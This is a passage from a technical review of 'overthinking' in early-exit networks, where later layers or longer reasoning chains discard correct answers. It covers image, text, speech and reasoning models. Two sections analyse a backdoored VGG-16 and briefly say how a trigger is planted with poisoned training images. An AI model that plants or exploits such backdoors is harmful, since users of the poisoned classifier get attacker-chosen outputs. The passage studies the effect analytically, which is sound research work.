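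The results for a Multi-Scale Dense Network show what this costs. The last column follows from the one before it.

| Dataset | Method | Correct answer lost at some exit | Wrong at every exit | Right at one exit or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 8.2% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| | Product | 3.8% | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| | Most confident so far | 2.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 29.2% | 12.6% | 87.4% |
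| | Product | 12.8% | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| | Most confident so far | 9.2% | 18.6% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Original | 15.1% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| | Product | 6.5% | 24.1% | 75.9% |
| | Most confident so far | 5.5% | 25.6% | 74.4% |

The third column also counts lost answers that the network recovers by the end, so its 29.2% for CIFAR-100 is not comparable with the 13-point gap that Kaya and colleagues found on that dataset. The product method removes more than half of the losses on CIFAR-100, but the share of images that no exit gets right rises from 12.6% to 16.4%.

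Accuracy at each exit hardly changes, although it improves somewhat on CIFAR-100. When Jazbec and colleagues applied the 2019 measure, the gap between cumulative and final accuracy shrank substantially, mainly because cumulative accuracy fell. A method that makes exits agree will shrink this gap even if it corrects no errors, so a smaller gap is not good evidence that a remedy works.

### Combining the answers of several exits

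If the earlier exits have useful information that the final classifier lacks, a system that combines their answers should be more accurate than the final classifier alone. Measuring this improvement is a better test than cumulative accuracy because the system has to choose an answer without seeing the label.

Wołczyk and colleagues designed their method, Zero Time Waste, around this idea. They freeze a trained network and add exits with two changes. Each exit receives the previous exit's class scores as extra input, so it can correct that exit's answer instead of starting again. Each exit then combines its own probabilities with those of all earlier exits:

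q(m, y) ∝ b(m, y) × p(1, y)^w(1) × … × p(m, y)^w(m)

Here p(j, y) is the probability of class y at exit j. The weights w and class factors b are learned from the training images, separately for each exit m.

Wołczyk and colleagues multiply the exits' probabilities because an average gives too much influence to one confident mistake. Suppose the first exit gives cat 0.90, dog 0.09 and horse 0.01, and the second gives 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Averaging selects cat, at 0.475 against 0.345 for dog. Multiplying with equal weights selects dog, at 0.054 against 0.045 for cat. In their tests on a ResNet-56, multiplying was consistently better than averaging, though the difference was negligible on CIFAR-10.

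Hindsight Improvability, their measure of how many of an exit's errors some earlier exit got right, has the same weakness as cumulative accuracy, which is that random guesses at earlier exits would raise it. It was lower for Zero Time Waste than for independent exits, but it would also be lower if the exits had merely learned to repeat each other's mistakes. Accuracy is more informative. The table gives the highest accuracy that Zero Time Waste reached without a limit on computation, averaged over three runs.

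| Network | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, combined | Tiny ImageNet, original | Tiny ImageNet, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.4% | 73.6% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 68.4% | 70.9% | 53.9% | 56.4% |
| Wide ResNet-32-4 | 75.1% | 76.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| MobileNet | 65.1% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |

Accuracy rose for every network, so the exits contain usable information that the final classifier misses. The average gain was about 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Kaya and colleagues found gaps of 13 and 14 points on these datasets, so combining the answers recovers roughly a fifth of the gap on CIFAR-100 and a tenth on Tiny ImageNet. These fractions are approximate because the two experiments used different exits.

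Some of the gain is not recovered knowledge either, because the added exits have convolutional layers that the original network lacks, and combining several imperfect classifiers usually helps even when they come from separate networks. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, independent exits with a confidence threshold already reached 71.5%, so the connections between exits and the combination of their predictions account for about 2 of the 3.2 points.

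One of the largest gains came on a task the main network had not been trained for. Wołczyk and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, gave it a new final layer for sorting retinal scans into four classes, and added exits. The network alone classified 94.6% of the scans correctly, and Zero Time Waste classified 98.5% correctly. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that earlier answers help most when the network's features do not quite fit the task. However, the comparison favours the exits, because their convolutional layers were trained on the scans, whereas only the final layer of the original network was.

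Early answers can also make the final result wrong. Zero Time Waste labelled some pictures of birds as aeroplanes because its early exits responded to blue sky, sharp edges and a grey silhouette, and their confidence was high enough to stop the network before later layers could correct the mistake.

Using earlier answers only to decide when to stop brings a smaller benefit. In 2026, Kubaty and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether continuing was worthwhile. For a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet with three-quarters of the full computation, accuracy was 66.23% when these networks used only the current exit's probabilities and 67.03% when they also used those from earlier exits. With a quarter of the computation, the earlier answers did not improve accuracy (50.67% against 50.82%).

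### What survives of the 2019 claim

Kaya and colleagues describe cumulative accuracy as the ideal a network could reach without overthinking. For VGG-16 that would be 75%, but reaching it means choosing the right answer from up to seven candidates for every image, which requires knowing the label. Preventing the later layers from changing any answer would be much worse, because VGG-16 would lose the 38 points it gains after exit 1. The 16-point gap between 75% and the network's final accuracy is an upper limit on the accuracy lost in the later layers, and an unknown part of it is disagreement that separate networks would also show.

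The evidence supports the narrower claim that ordinary image networks replace correct internal answers with wrong ones. With 100 or 200 classes, this happens far more often than guessing would explain, and some of the lost information can be recovered without labels. The evidence that later layers do net harm is much weaker. Net harm requires accuracy to fall in later layers, and on Tiny ImageNet it fell only in VGG-16, and only slightly.

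Kaya and colleagues report one case of clear harm. They examined a VGG-16 with a backdoor, meaning it had been trained to label any CIFAR-10 image "dog" if there was a small white square in the corner. On images with the square, exit 4 was right 87% of the time, exit 5 76%, exit 6 38% and the final classifier 12%. Between exit 4 and the end, the share of images that went from right to wrong exceeded the share that went from wrong to right by 75 percentage points. Using exit 4's answer for every such image would be far more accurate than running the whole network, and it would not require knowing which answers were correct.

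## Why later layers undo a correct classification

A network probably loses some correct answers on the way to its last layer just because classifiers ordinarily disagree on some inputs. Researchers have proposed several causes for the other losses, including irrelevant detail in the image, randomness in training, and test images that differ from the training images. The cause is known in only one case, when an attacker has trained the network to make mistakes.

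### Irrelevant detail in the image

Kaya and colleagues suggest that late layers respond to details that have nothing to do with the correct label. They based this idea on the 46 of 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images that only the first exit of their frozen VGG-16 classified correctly. Some of these images contain objects from more than one class. In their account, the first exit recognises the most prominent object, and deeper layers then pick up finer details that point to another class.

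Grad-CAM heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, showed what each classifier responded to. The map for the first exit's correct label covered the general structure of the picture, while the map for the final classifier's wrong label picked out fine details. In one picture, the simple shape of a banana led the first exit to the right label, but the banana's exposed top led the final classifier to predict "ice cream".

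This evidence comes from 46 selected images, less than 3% of the roughly 1,600 on which VGG-16 lost a correct answer. Luck is also hardest to rule out on these images, because none of the later classifiers agreed with the first exit. All six later classifiers were wrong on the same 2,550 or so images, and the first exit got 46 of these (1.8%) right. Random guessing among 200 classes would get about 13 right, so the first exit did better than chance, but its correct answers on these images could come from a rough match in colour or shape.

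The heat maps also lack a comparison with images that the final classifier gets right. If it responds to fine details on those images too, that response doesn't explain its errors. VGG-16 gains correct answers on 38% of the images after the first exit, and fine detail may well make those gains possible. A more direct test would be to cover the top of the banana and check whether the final label changes back.

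Some pictures also contain several objects, but Tiny ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a final classifier that correctly identifies an unlabeled object is still counted as wrong.

### Coarse features at every depth

How well the fine-detail explanation holds depends on how features change with depth. In a network like VGG-16, the receptive field, which is the patch of the image that each number in a feature map depends on, grows from layer to layer. In his Delft master's thesis, Voorhout considered this growth central to the explanation and looked for overthinking in Multi-Scale Dense Networks, which have coarse features covering the whole image at every depth.

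These networks overthink too. Voorhout counted an image as overthought if some exit classified it correctly and any later exit got it wrong, even if the network recovered the answer afterwards. His networks overthought on 18.45% of the CIFAR-100 test images and 15.50% of those in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Jazbec and colleagues found 29.2% for the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, so the rate probably depends a lot on the exits and the training. Voorhout also drew heat maps for a network with ten exits and saw no pattern in what each exit responded to, but he illustrates this with a single image, so it is no stronger evidence than the banana example.

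The thesis shows that overthinking does not require a growing receptive field. Fine detail may still mislead VGG-16, and Voorhout allows that this explanation may be correct for conventional networks. Fine detail could also play a part in Multi-Scale Dense Networks, because information from their fine maps flows into the coarse ones at every layer, so a deep exit can draw on details that an early exit lacked.

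### Predicting the right exit from the image

Voorhout next asked whether overthinking has any basis in the images. If each exit specialises in a certain kind of image, a separate network that receives only the image should be able to predict which exit suits it. He trained a Multi-Scale Dense Network with five exits and labelled each image with an exit that classified it correctly, leaving out images that every exit got wrong. He then trained a ResNet-34 to predict these labels.

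At first he labelled each image with its earliest correct exit. This made the labels very lopsided, because the first exit got 75% of the CIFAR-100 training images right, and the ResNet learned nothing useful. He then took the labels from held-out images, where the first exit was right only 61% of the time, and chose the correct exit with the highest score:

score = 1 / (λ × millions of FLOPs) + confidence

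The constant λ sets how much computation affects an exit's score. With λ = 5, an exit that uses 10 million FLOPs and has a confidence of 0.90 scores 0.02 + 0.90 = 0.92. A deeper exit that uses 50 million FLOPs and has a confidence of 0.91 scores 0.004 + 0.91 = 0.914, so the image gets the earlier exit's label. If the deeper exit's confidence were 0.95, the image would get the deeper exit's label instead.

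To check that the method could find specialisation where it existed, Voorhout built it into a dataset called Max-Min MNIST. Each image is a black square with one, two or four handwritten digits. The correct answer is the digit itself if there is only one, and otherwise the largest digit minus the smallest. Early and late exits did equally well on single digits, but late exits did much better on four. He stopped training the network after five passes through the data to keep this difference large. For the two ordinary datasets, he made the task easier by having the ResNet choose only between the first and last exits.

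| Dataset | Exits to choose from | Correct predictions | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Min MNIST | 5 | 51.83% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 43.25% | about 50% |
| SVHN | 2 | 49.92% | about 50% |

Always choosing the most common label on Max-Min MNIST would give 27% accuracy, so the ResNet clearly learned a link between images and exits there. It learned none on the ordinary datasets, and Voorhout concluded that the exits probably do not specialise.

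The CIFAR-100 figure is odd, though, because a two-way predictor that is right 43% of the time would be right 57% of the time with its answers reversed. The result therefore doesn't look like a simple absence of signal. The ResNet may have mostly given the answer that was less common in the test set.

The labels are a bigger problem because many of them don't reflect overthinking, which happens when the first exit gets an image right and the last gets it wrong. Both exits classify many images correctly, and the labels for these depend only on computation and small differences in confidence. A network could therefore fail to predict the labels overall even if the overthought images had something in common.

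Voorhout also tested whether the images that each exit classified correctly differed in clutter. He measured how many frequency components are needed to rebuild each image to within 2%, because cluttered images need more of the high frequencies that carry fine detail. The group averages differed by much less than the spread within each group. This is mild evidence against the fine-detail hypothesis, but the test is not very sensitive, since it also found no difference on Max-Min MNIST, where the ResNet had detected one.

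### Randomness in training

Voorhout proposes that overthinking arises by chance during training. Joint training minimises the combined error of all the exits, so an update that improves four exits but makes the fifth worse on some image can still reduce the total. Which exit gets worse depends on the state of the network at the time, and therefore on random factors such as the initial weights and the order of the training images. When a late exit gets worse, the network overthinks on that image.

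If he is right, most lost answers are the same phenomenon as the disagreement between separately trained copies of a network. He did not test this. He says it seems the most likely theory once specialisation is ruled out, but his experiments could not rule that out conclusively. One test would be to train the same network several times and compare the lists of images whose correct answers were lost. The same images should appear on every list if the images themselves are responsible, whereas the lists should overlap only slightly if chance is responsible, after allowing for some images being harder than others.

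Joint training can't be the whole explanation, because frozen networks overthink too. In the frozen VGG-16, training the internal classifiers didn't change the network's own weights, so there was no trade-off between exits. The network still misclassified 16% of the images after an internal classifier had classified them correctly. Random initial weights and image order could matter in frozen networks, but not through a trade-off between exits.

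He also reduced overthinking with two techniques. One passes each exit's result to the next exit, and the other trains the earlier exits to match the final classifier's probabilities. When he used both in the second half of training, the share of images on which the network overthought fell from 18.45% to 14.33% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.50% to 11.29% on SVHN. This drop does not show what causes overthinking, because exits that agree more often will lose fewer correct answers whatever made them disagree.

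### Corrupted and shifted images

Overthinking on ordinary test images is hard to separate from chance, but it becomes more pronounced when the images differ from the training images. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) trained networks with six exits, all exits jointly, on clean CIFAR images and tested them on images with noise, blur, fog, heavy compression and similar damage. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network without exits and the share of images that at least one classifier in the six-exit network got right. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

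| Network and images | Ordinary network | At least one classifier right | Difference | Share of the ordinary network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 3.3 points | 48% |
| VGG-16, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 80.3% | 9.9 points | 34% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 5.1 points | 58% |
| ResNet-56, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 80.1% | 13.4 points | 40% |
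| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 83.6% | 14.7 points | 47% |
| ResNet-56, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 60.3% | 18.1 points | 31% |

Corruption widens the gap in percentage points, but the gap becomes a smaller share of the errors because corruption also adds many images that no exit classifies correctly. Part of each gap is a difference between two networks, since the ordinary network was separate from the one with exits. Mehra and colleagues also measured the effect more directly, within the networks with exits, by counting the images that one exit classified correctly and a later exit got wrong. The share of these images rose under corruption.

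Little of the gap is recoverable in practice. On corrupted images, rules that work without the true label, such as a confidence threshold, were only about one point more accurate than the last layer. Mehra and colleagues divide the failures of such a rule into "underthinking" and "overthinking", using both terms in their own senses. Underthinking is stopping before the first correct exit, and overthinking is stopping after it, at an exit that is wrong. If only the third of six exits is right, stopping at the second is underthinking and stopping at the fifth is overthinking. Both became more common on corrupted images. A stricter rule reduced underthinking but increased overthinking by about as much, so accuracy barely changed.

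They name poor calibration and inconsistent predictions across exits as the main causes. Confidence matched accuracy less well at every exit when the images were corrupted. Poor calibration can explain why a rule based on confidence stops at the wrong exit, but not why a late layer has the wrong answer. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number changes its confidence without changing its answer, so a badly calibrated exit can still rank the right class first.

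AugMix, a training method that mixes altered versions of each image and penalises the network for treating them differently, improved calibration and reduced both kinds of failure. Another remedy adjusted batch normalisation to fit the corrupted images. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's numbers, normally using averages recorded in training. The adjustment raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 10 points but left overthinking unchanged, with the network still losing correct answers at the same rate.

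Other experiments suggest why late layers might handle unfamiliar images badly. According to *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), the early layers of a large network separate the classes and the remaining layers, the "tunnel", mostly compress the result. Linear classifiers trained at each layer on images from ten CIFAR-100 classes outside the network's training data became less accurate with depth in the tunnel, and the hidden states varied in fewer independent directions. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) gives neural collapse in the intermediate layers as the likely cause of the lower accuracy. In neural collapse, the hidden states of all images in a class gather around the class average, which suits the training classes but discards distinctions that other images may need.

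Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, compared layers on images that showed the same classes under changed conditions. They froze trained networks, trained new linear classifiers on the shifted images, and measured how much the best intermediate layer beat the last hidden state. For ResNets, the gain was 16.8 points on coloured digits whose colours no longer predicted the label as they had in training, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100. For vision transformers, the gains were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2.

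These gains are in the accuracy of single layers, so they can't come from adding up lucky answers across exits. They are the best evidence that late layers can do net harm to untampered networks, though mainly to convolutional ones. Earlier layers also kept their advantage when the new classifiers were trained only on the original images. In that setting, Uselis and Oh report gains of 7% on the coloured digits and 20% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, although they used shifted images to choose the layer.

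Distribution shift does not explain why later layers undo correct classifications of ordinary test images, because those images come from the same source as the training images. A few of them may be unusual enough for later layers to misclassify, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Early layers trained to serve later ones

Joint training could also cause trouble by favouring the deep exits. *Confidence-Gated Training for Efficient Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Mokssit, Karrakchou and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "training overthinking". Even when the first exit classifies a training image correctly, errors at deeper exits change the early layers that all the exits share. Those layers become better at preparing features for the deeper exits and worse at supporting an answer of their own.

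The proposed remedy changes how much each exit contributes to training, image by image. In the hard version, a deeper exit learns from an image only if every earlier exit was wrong or had too little confidence. This left the last of three exits with few images to learn from, and its error stalled at about 0.80 while the others reached 0.62 to 0.65. The soft version therefore reduces the deeper exits' contribution without removing it. Each exit has a gate, and a deeper exit's weight is the product of the gates before it:

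gate = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−(s − τ))

Here s is the exit's confidence and τ is the threshold. Mokssit and colleagues intend the gate to be close to 1 for uncertain predictions and close to 0 for confident ones. But s and τ both lie between 0 and 1, so the formula as printed always gives a value between 0.27 and 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9, the gate is 0.48 for a fully confident exit and 0.69 for an exit with a confidence of 0.1. The soft version is therefore quite close to giving deeper exits a fixed, lower weight.

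It improved on BranchyNet in both tests. On Indian Pines, where the task is to identify the ground cover in each pixel of an aerial image, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 88% to 95%, and the share of pixels that reached the last exit fell from 41.7% to 18.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the F1 score rose from 89% to 91.5%, though another method, ClassyNet, scored 94%.

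These benchmarks are small, and the results are scores and exit shares, not counts of correct answers lost in later layers. Poorly prepared early layers also make the first exits wrong more often, which explains why a network needs its later layers better than it explains why those layers would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Better early exits could even increase the measured destructive effect, because there would be more correct answers to lose.

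### A backdoor with a known cause

The clearest case is the backdoored VGG-16 that Kaya and colleagues studied, which labelled CIFAR-10 images "dog" when they had a small white square in the corner. It still classified 92% of clean images correctly. An attacker who controls a network's training usually plants a backdoor by adding training images that contain the trigger, here the white square, and carry the attacker's chosen label.

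The backdoored network was frozen before the internal classifiers were added, so the backdoor did not change. The attack had little effect before the fourth exit. From there, accuracy on images with the square fell from 87% to 12% at the final classifier, which labelled 98% of these images "dog". One in ten CIFAR-10 images is a dog, so about 10 of the 12 points probably come from images for which the attacker's label happened to be right.

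Here the cause of the lost answers is clear, because the attacker trained the network to let the square override the rest of the picture. The experiment shows that a small, local detail can make late layers discard a correct classification. This makes the fine-detail hypothesis more plausible but doesn't confirm it, since nobody trained the ordinary VGG-16 to classify a banana as ice cream. Accidental patterns in the training data could have a similar effect, as with the coloured digits. In language models shown false demonstrations, the wrong answer also has an identifiable source, because the model may copy it from the prompt.

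The result could partly depend on the images used to train the exits. If those images did not include the square, the early exits would not have learned to associate it with dogs, and it would not affect their answers even if the early layers had already detected it. The figures therefore show where the square begins to change the answer, which may be later than the first layer that detects it.

When the network stopped at a confidence threshold of 0.8, it classified 84% of the triggered images correctly, and the share labelled "dog" fell from 98% to 17%, of which about 10 points are probably real dogs. This works because most triggered images reach high confidence in the right class before the late layers override it. Ordinary images that the network classifies correctly at first and then gets wrong have an average confidence in the correct class of only about 0.3, so most of them do not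 exit early and continue to the layers that misclassify them.

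## Overthinking in text classifiers, repeated layers and chains of reasoning

Researchers have also used the word "overthinking" for text and speech models, networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, and models that write out their reasoning. These models may use too many layers, repetitions or words. As in image networks, overthinking can be wasteful or destructive, and published figures often combine the two.

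### Fine-tuned text models and the patience rule

BERT and ALBERT are transformers, and the versions discussed here have twelve layers each. Researchers pretrain them on large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune them (train them further) on one task, such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. The task has a fixed set of labels, so researchers can attach internal classifiers to these models much as Kaya and colleagues did to image networks.

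Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, added a linear classifier after every layer and trained them all together with the network. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, ALBERT's error rate rose after the tenth layer, so an inner layer beat the last one. The entropy of the predictions kept falling, which means the model became more confident as it became less accurate. Ordinary image networks rarely show such a fall in layer accuracy, and the evidence for it here is one model on a dataset with only 3,700 training pairs. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses "overthinking" to mean this kind of possible drop in performance at a later layer.

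Zhou and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold with a patience rule. The network stops once a set number of classifiers in a row have each repeated the previous classifier's answer. Suppose the patience is 2 and the classifiers answer yes, no, no, no. The second answer differs from the first, so the count stays at zero. The third answer raises it to 1 and the fourth to 2, so the network stops at the fourth layer and answers no. One overconfident classifier can't end the computation. The rule also works when the output is a number, such as a similarity rating, because the count can rise whenever the number barely changes from one classifier to the next.

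They also derived a condition under which patience makes a two-label classifier more accurate. Let n be the number of internal classifiers, t the patience, q the error rate of each internal classifier and p that of the final one. The rule helps if

n − t < (1/(2q))^t × (p/q) − p

With n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a patience of 4 satisfies the condition, since the left side is 8 and the right side is 19.4. A patience of 3 fails it, since the two sides are 9 and 7.7. The result must assume that the classifiers make largely independent mistakes. If they always agreed, a patience of 4 would stop every input at the fifth layer with a 20% error rate, twice that of the final classifier.

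With a patience of 6, ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests, rose slightly, from 80.4 to 80.9. A patience of 6 cannot stop an input before the seventh layer, and the speed-up implies that inputs used between seven and eight layers on average, so most left almost as soon as the rule allowed. The higher score may come from training with internal classifiers rather than from avoiding overthinking, because the original ALBERT was trained without them and adding them during training can itself improve a network.

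BERT lost between 0.1 and 0.9 points on the three tasks that Zhou and colleagues report. They suspect that its middle layers perform worse because pretraining never connected them to an output layer. ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve layers, which may make its middle layers easier for a classifier to use.

A later method, *COSEE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trains each classifier mainly on the inputs likely to stop there. At every training step, it simulates early exits at several random thresholds, finds where each input would exit, and gives that input more weight at classifiers near that exit. The table shows the paper's comparison on BERT. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for MRPC and QQP, which use F1. The patience rule ran about twice as fast as the full model, and COSEE ran 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast.

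| Task | Full BERT | Patience rule | COSEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 66.4 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 88.9 | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.5 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.5 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| MNLI (inference with three labels) | 84.6 | 79.8 | 83.4 |

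COSEE scored 0.3 to 1.2 points below the full model on four tasks but beat it on the other two, RTE and QQP, which He and colleagues take as a sign that it relieves overthinking. At this speed, the patience rule did worse than the full model on every task. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, likewise report speed-ups of 1.70 to 2.10 times with performance falling by less than 2%. Fine-tuned text models therefore run many unnecessary layers, but stopping early seldom recovers more correct answers than it loses.

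### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser produces a whole sentence, so its answer at each layer can be partly right. In *Avoid Overthinking in Self-Supervised Models for Speech Recognition*, Berrebbi, Yan and Watanabe (2022) attached exits to HuBERT Large, a 24-layer transformer, from the tenth layer on. They measured each layer's transcript by its word error rate, roughly the number of wrong words divided by the number of words spoken. By their definition, the model overthinks on a recording if some earlier transcript, even an incorrect one, has no more errors than the last one.

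Fewer than 10% of the recordings needed the last layer to reach their best transcript. On LibriSpeech, the audiobook recordings used in training, the last layer's transcript was still as good as the best one in more than 90% of cases. On Common Voice, whose recordings differ from the training data in accent and noise, it was worse in more than 22%. This agrees with the finding that image networks lose more of their early correct answers on unfamiliar images. However, the best of about fifteen transcripts was chosen by comparing them with the correct one, so some of its advantage is due to chance.

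The patience rule worked badly here because transcripts keep changing in small ways from layer to layer. When it skipped about 21% of the layers, it ran past an equally good or better transcript on 68% of the recordings. A confidence threshold with the same saving did so on 53%, and Berrebbi and colleagues' own rule, which stops once enough of the predicted words are in a dictionary, on 49%. For the sentence "he left everything behind", the patience rule ran all 24 layers, the confidence rule stopped at layer 13 with "everthing", and the dictionary rule stopped at layer 15 with the correct sentence.

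### The same layers applied again and again

ALBERT always applies its shared layer twelve times, but other recurrent networks can repeat their layers as often as a problem requires. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal et al., 2022) studies networks that are trained on small problems, such as small mazes, and then run for more repetitions on larger ones. Earlier work had shown that recurrent networks can solve larger problems than they trained on in this way, while ordinary feed-forward networks cannot.

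Bansal and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean that such a network's answers deteriorate when it runs too long. This can happen because of how the network is trained. If h(t) is the network's state after t repetitions, the next state is h(t+1) = f(h(t)), where f is the repeated block of layers. A finished solution lasts only if f leaves it unchanged, but if training checks the answer after, say, 30 repetitions, nothing penalises a change at the 31st. Small errors then add up. If each further repetition left a correct answer intact 99% of the time and never repaired a wrong one, only 37% of the correct answers would remain after 100 more repetitions.

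One remedy for overthinking in a network that repeats its layers more times than it did in training is to give it a copy of the original problem at every repetition and train it in a way that discourages it from relying on the number of repetitions. An ordinary image network cannot fail in quite this way because it never runs past its trained depth.

### Waste in chains of reasoning

Most current uses of "overthinking" concern reasoning models, language models that write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Every token of the chain passes through all the layers, so longer reasoning lengthens the text without adding depth. To see what a model would answer partway, researchers cut the chain off and prompt for an answer. They need no internal classifier because the answer comes from the model's ordinary last layer.

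The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes failure to stop as the main pattern when models check their work. They reach a correct answer and keep deliberating. Some keep reasoning even when the prompt tells them to answer directly or gives them the correct answer.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens in five reasoning models came after the model had already reached its final answer. This waste is close to what Wang and colleagues (2017) meant by overthinking, using a network too large for easy inputs.

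Min and colleagues built a stopping rule that checks for a stable, confident answer once the model starts repeating itself. It removed 26.2% of the tokens on average without lowering average accuracy. For a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, accuracy went from 90.0% to 89.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 57.6% to 55.6% on OlympiadBench, a harder set. Accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that is a gain of only three questions out of 30.

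Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, define the ideal stopping point as the first place where the chain reaches the model's own final answer, right or wrong. A small classifier that they trained to detect this point shortened the chains by 14–55% on average. The definition doesn't account for cases where a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. In an example from *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a model with a budget of about 4,000 tokens correctly answers 220 to a counting problem. With about 8,000 tokens, it writes that it may have overcounted and changes the answer to 198. A perfect detector, by the *TERMINATOR* definition, would stop where 198 first appears and so keep the mistake.

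### Correct answers abandoned during reasoning

The change from 220 to 198 is one of 80 randomly chosen cases in *When More Thinking Hurts* where a longer budget turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and dropped the correct answer. Because the sample includes only cases where the answer got worse, it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

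In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call extra reasoning "verbose" if the model keeps its correct answer and "harmful" if it ends with a wrong one. To tell the two apart, they cut each chain of reasoning before the first line and after every line, and made the model answer at each cut. The table gives the rates they measured for two language models on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and on the 2025 AIME, where the answers are whole numbers.

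| Model and test | Correct with no reasoning | Correct after the full chain | Correct at some point | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The last column is the gap between cumulative and final accuracy that Kaya and colleagues used for image networks, with lines of text in place of exits. It has the same weakness, and here there are far more chances to be right by luck, because a Qwen3 chain on AIME averages 372 lines. Lucky guesses are also more likely on GPQA, where each question has four options. Qwen3 gets 37.0% of GPQA questions right with no reasoning and 44.2% wrong at the end. If the two were independent, 16% of the questions would count as lost just because the initial guess was right.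 The true overlap is probably smaller, since easy questions tend to be right both times, but lucky guesses at hundreds of later lines would add to the number counted as lost. The AIME percentages all fit whole numbers of questions out of 36, so the 33.3% may be only twelve questions.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation for harmful overthinking by comparing question formats. Lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but on tests that combine pictures and text, the rate of harmful overthinking was 0.11 for multiple-choice questions and 0.24 for open-ended ones. However, the comparison pools several benchmarks, so the open-ended questions may also have been harder and produced longer chains of reasoning.

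They also tried a version of the patience rule that stops when the answer stays the same over several successive lines. With a patience of 5, it shortened the chains by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some of the chains it stopped at a wrong answer would have reached the right one if they had continued.

A second study, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), found much lower rates. It compares the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops at a given point in a chain with the probability that it will be correct if the model continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when the first probability is higher. For example, two chains can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly while the current answer has a 75% chance of being correct in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping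 helps in the first chain and hurts in the second, so knowing only the chance that the final answer will be correct is not enough to decide when to stop.

They made a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model give an answer every 512 tokens as it worked on MATH-500. The first correct answer in each chain that had one within 2,048 tokens became a starting point, giving 379 in total. They generated four new continuations from each point, and 96.4% of these ended correctly, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the answer. This may slightly overstate the harm, because selecting points where the answer is correct favours lucky answers. In a separate count over whole chains, 3.4% were correct at an early checkpoint and wrong at the end.

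Several differences could explain the gap between 3.4% and the 20–33% that Caldarella and colleagues report, including the models and the questions. Question difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason, because the rate was still only 3.8% on OlympiadBench, where final accuracy was 48.8%. More frequent checks found more losses in a matched set of 240 chains, with 5 found by checking every 512 tokens and 7 by checking every 256.

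Repeated sampling also made it possible to test whether the same inputs lose their answers again, which the image studies did not do. Zhou, Rong and Lin generated eight chains for each of 367 problems. If all problems were equally prone to losses, none should have lost its answer in five or more of its eight chains, but five problems did. The ten most affected problems produced 40% of all losses. These losses therefore depend on the problem as well as on chance, although the same pattern would appear if the model wavered between two answers on some problems.

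An intermediate answer can also be worse than the final one. At 90 of the starting points, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence into the chain stating that the earlier work was mistaken and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was correct only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the time when it went on reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

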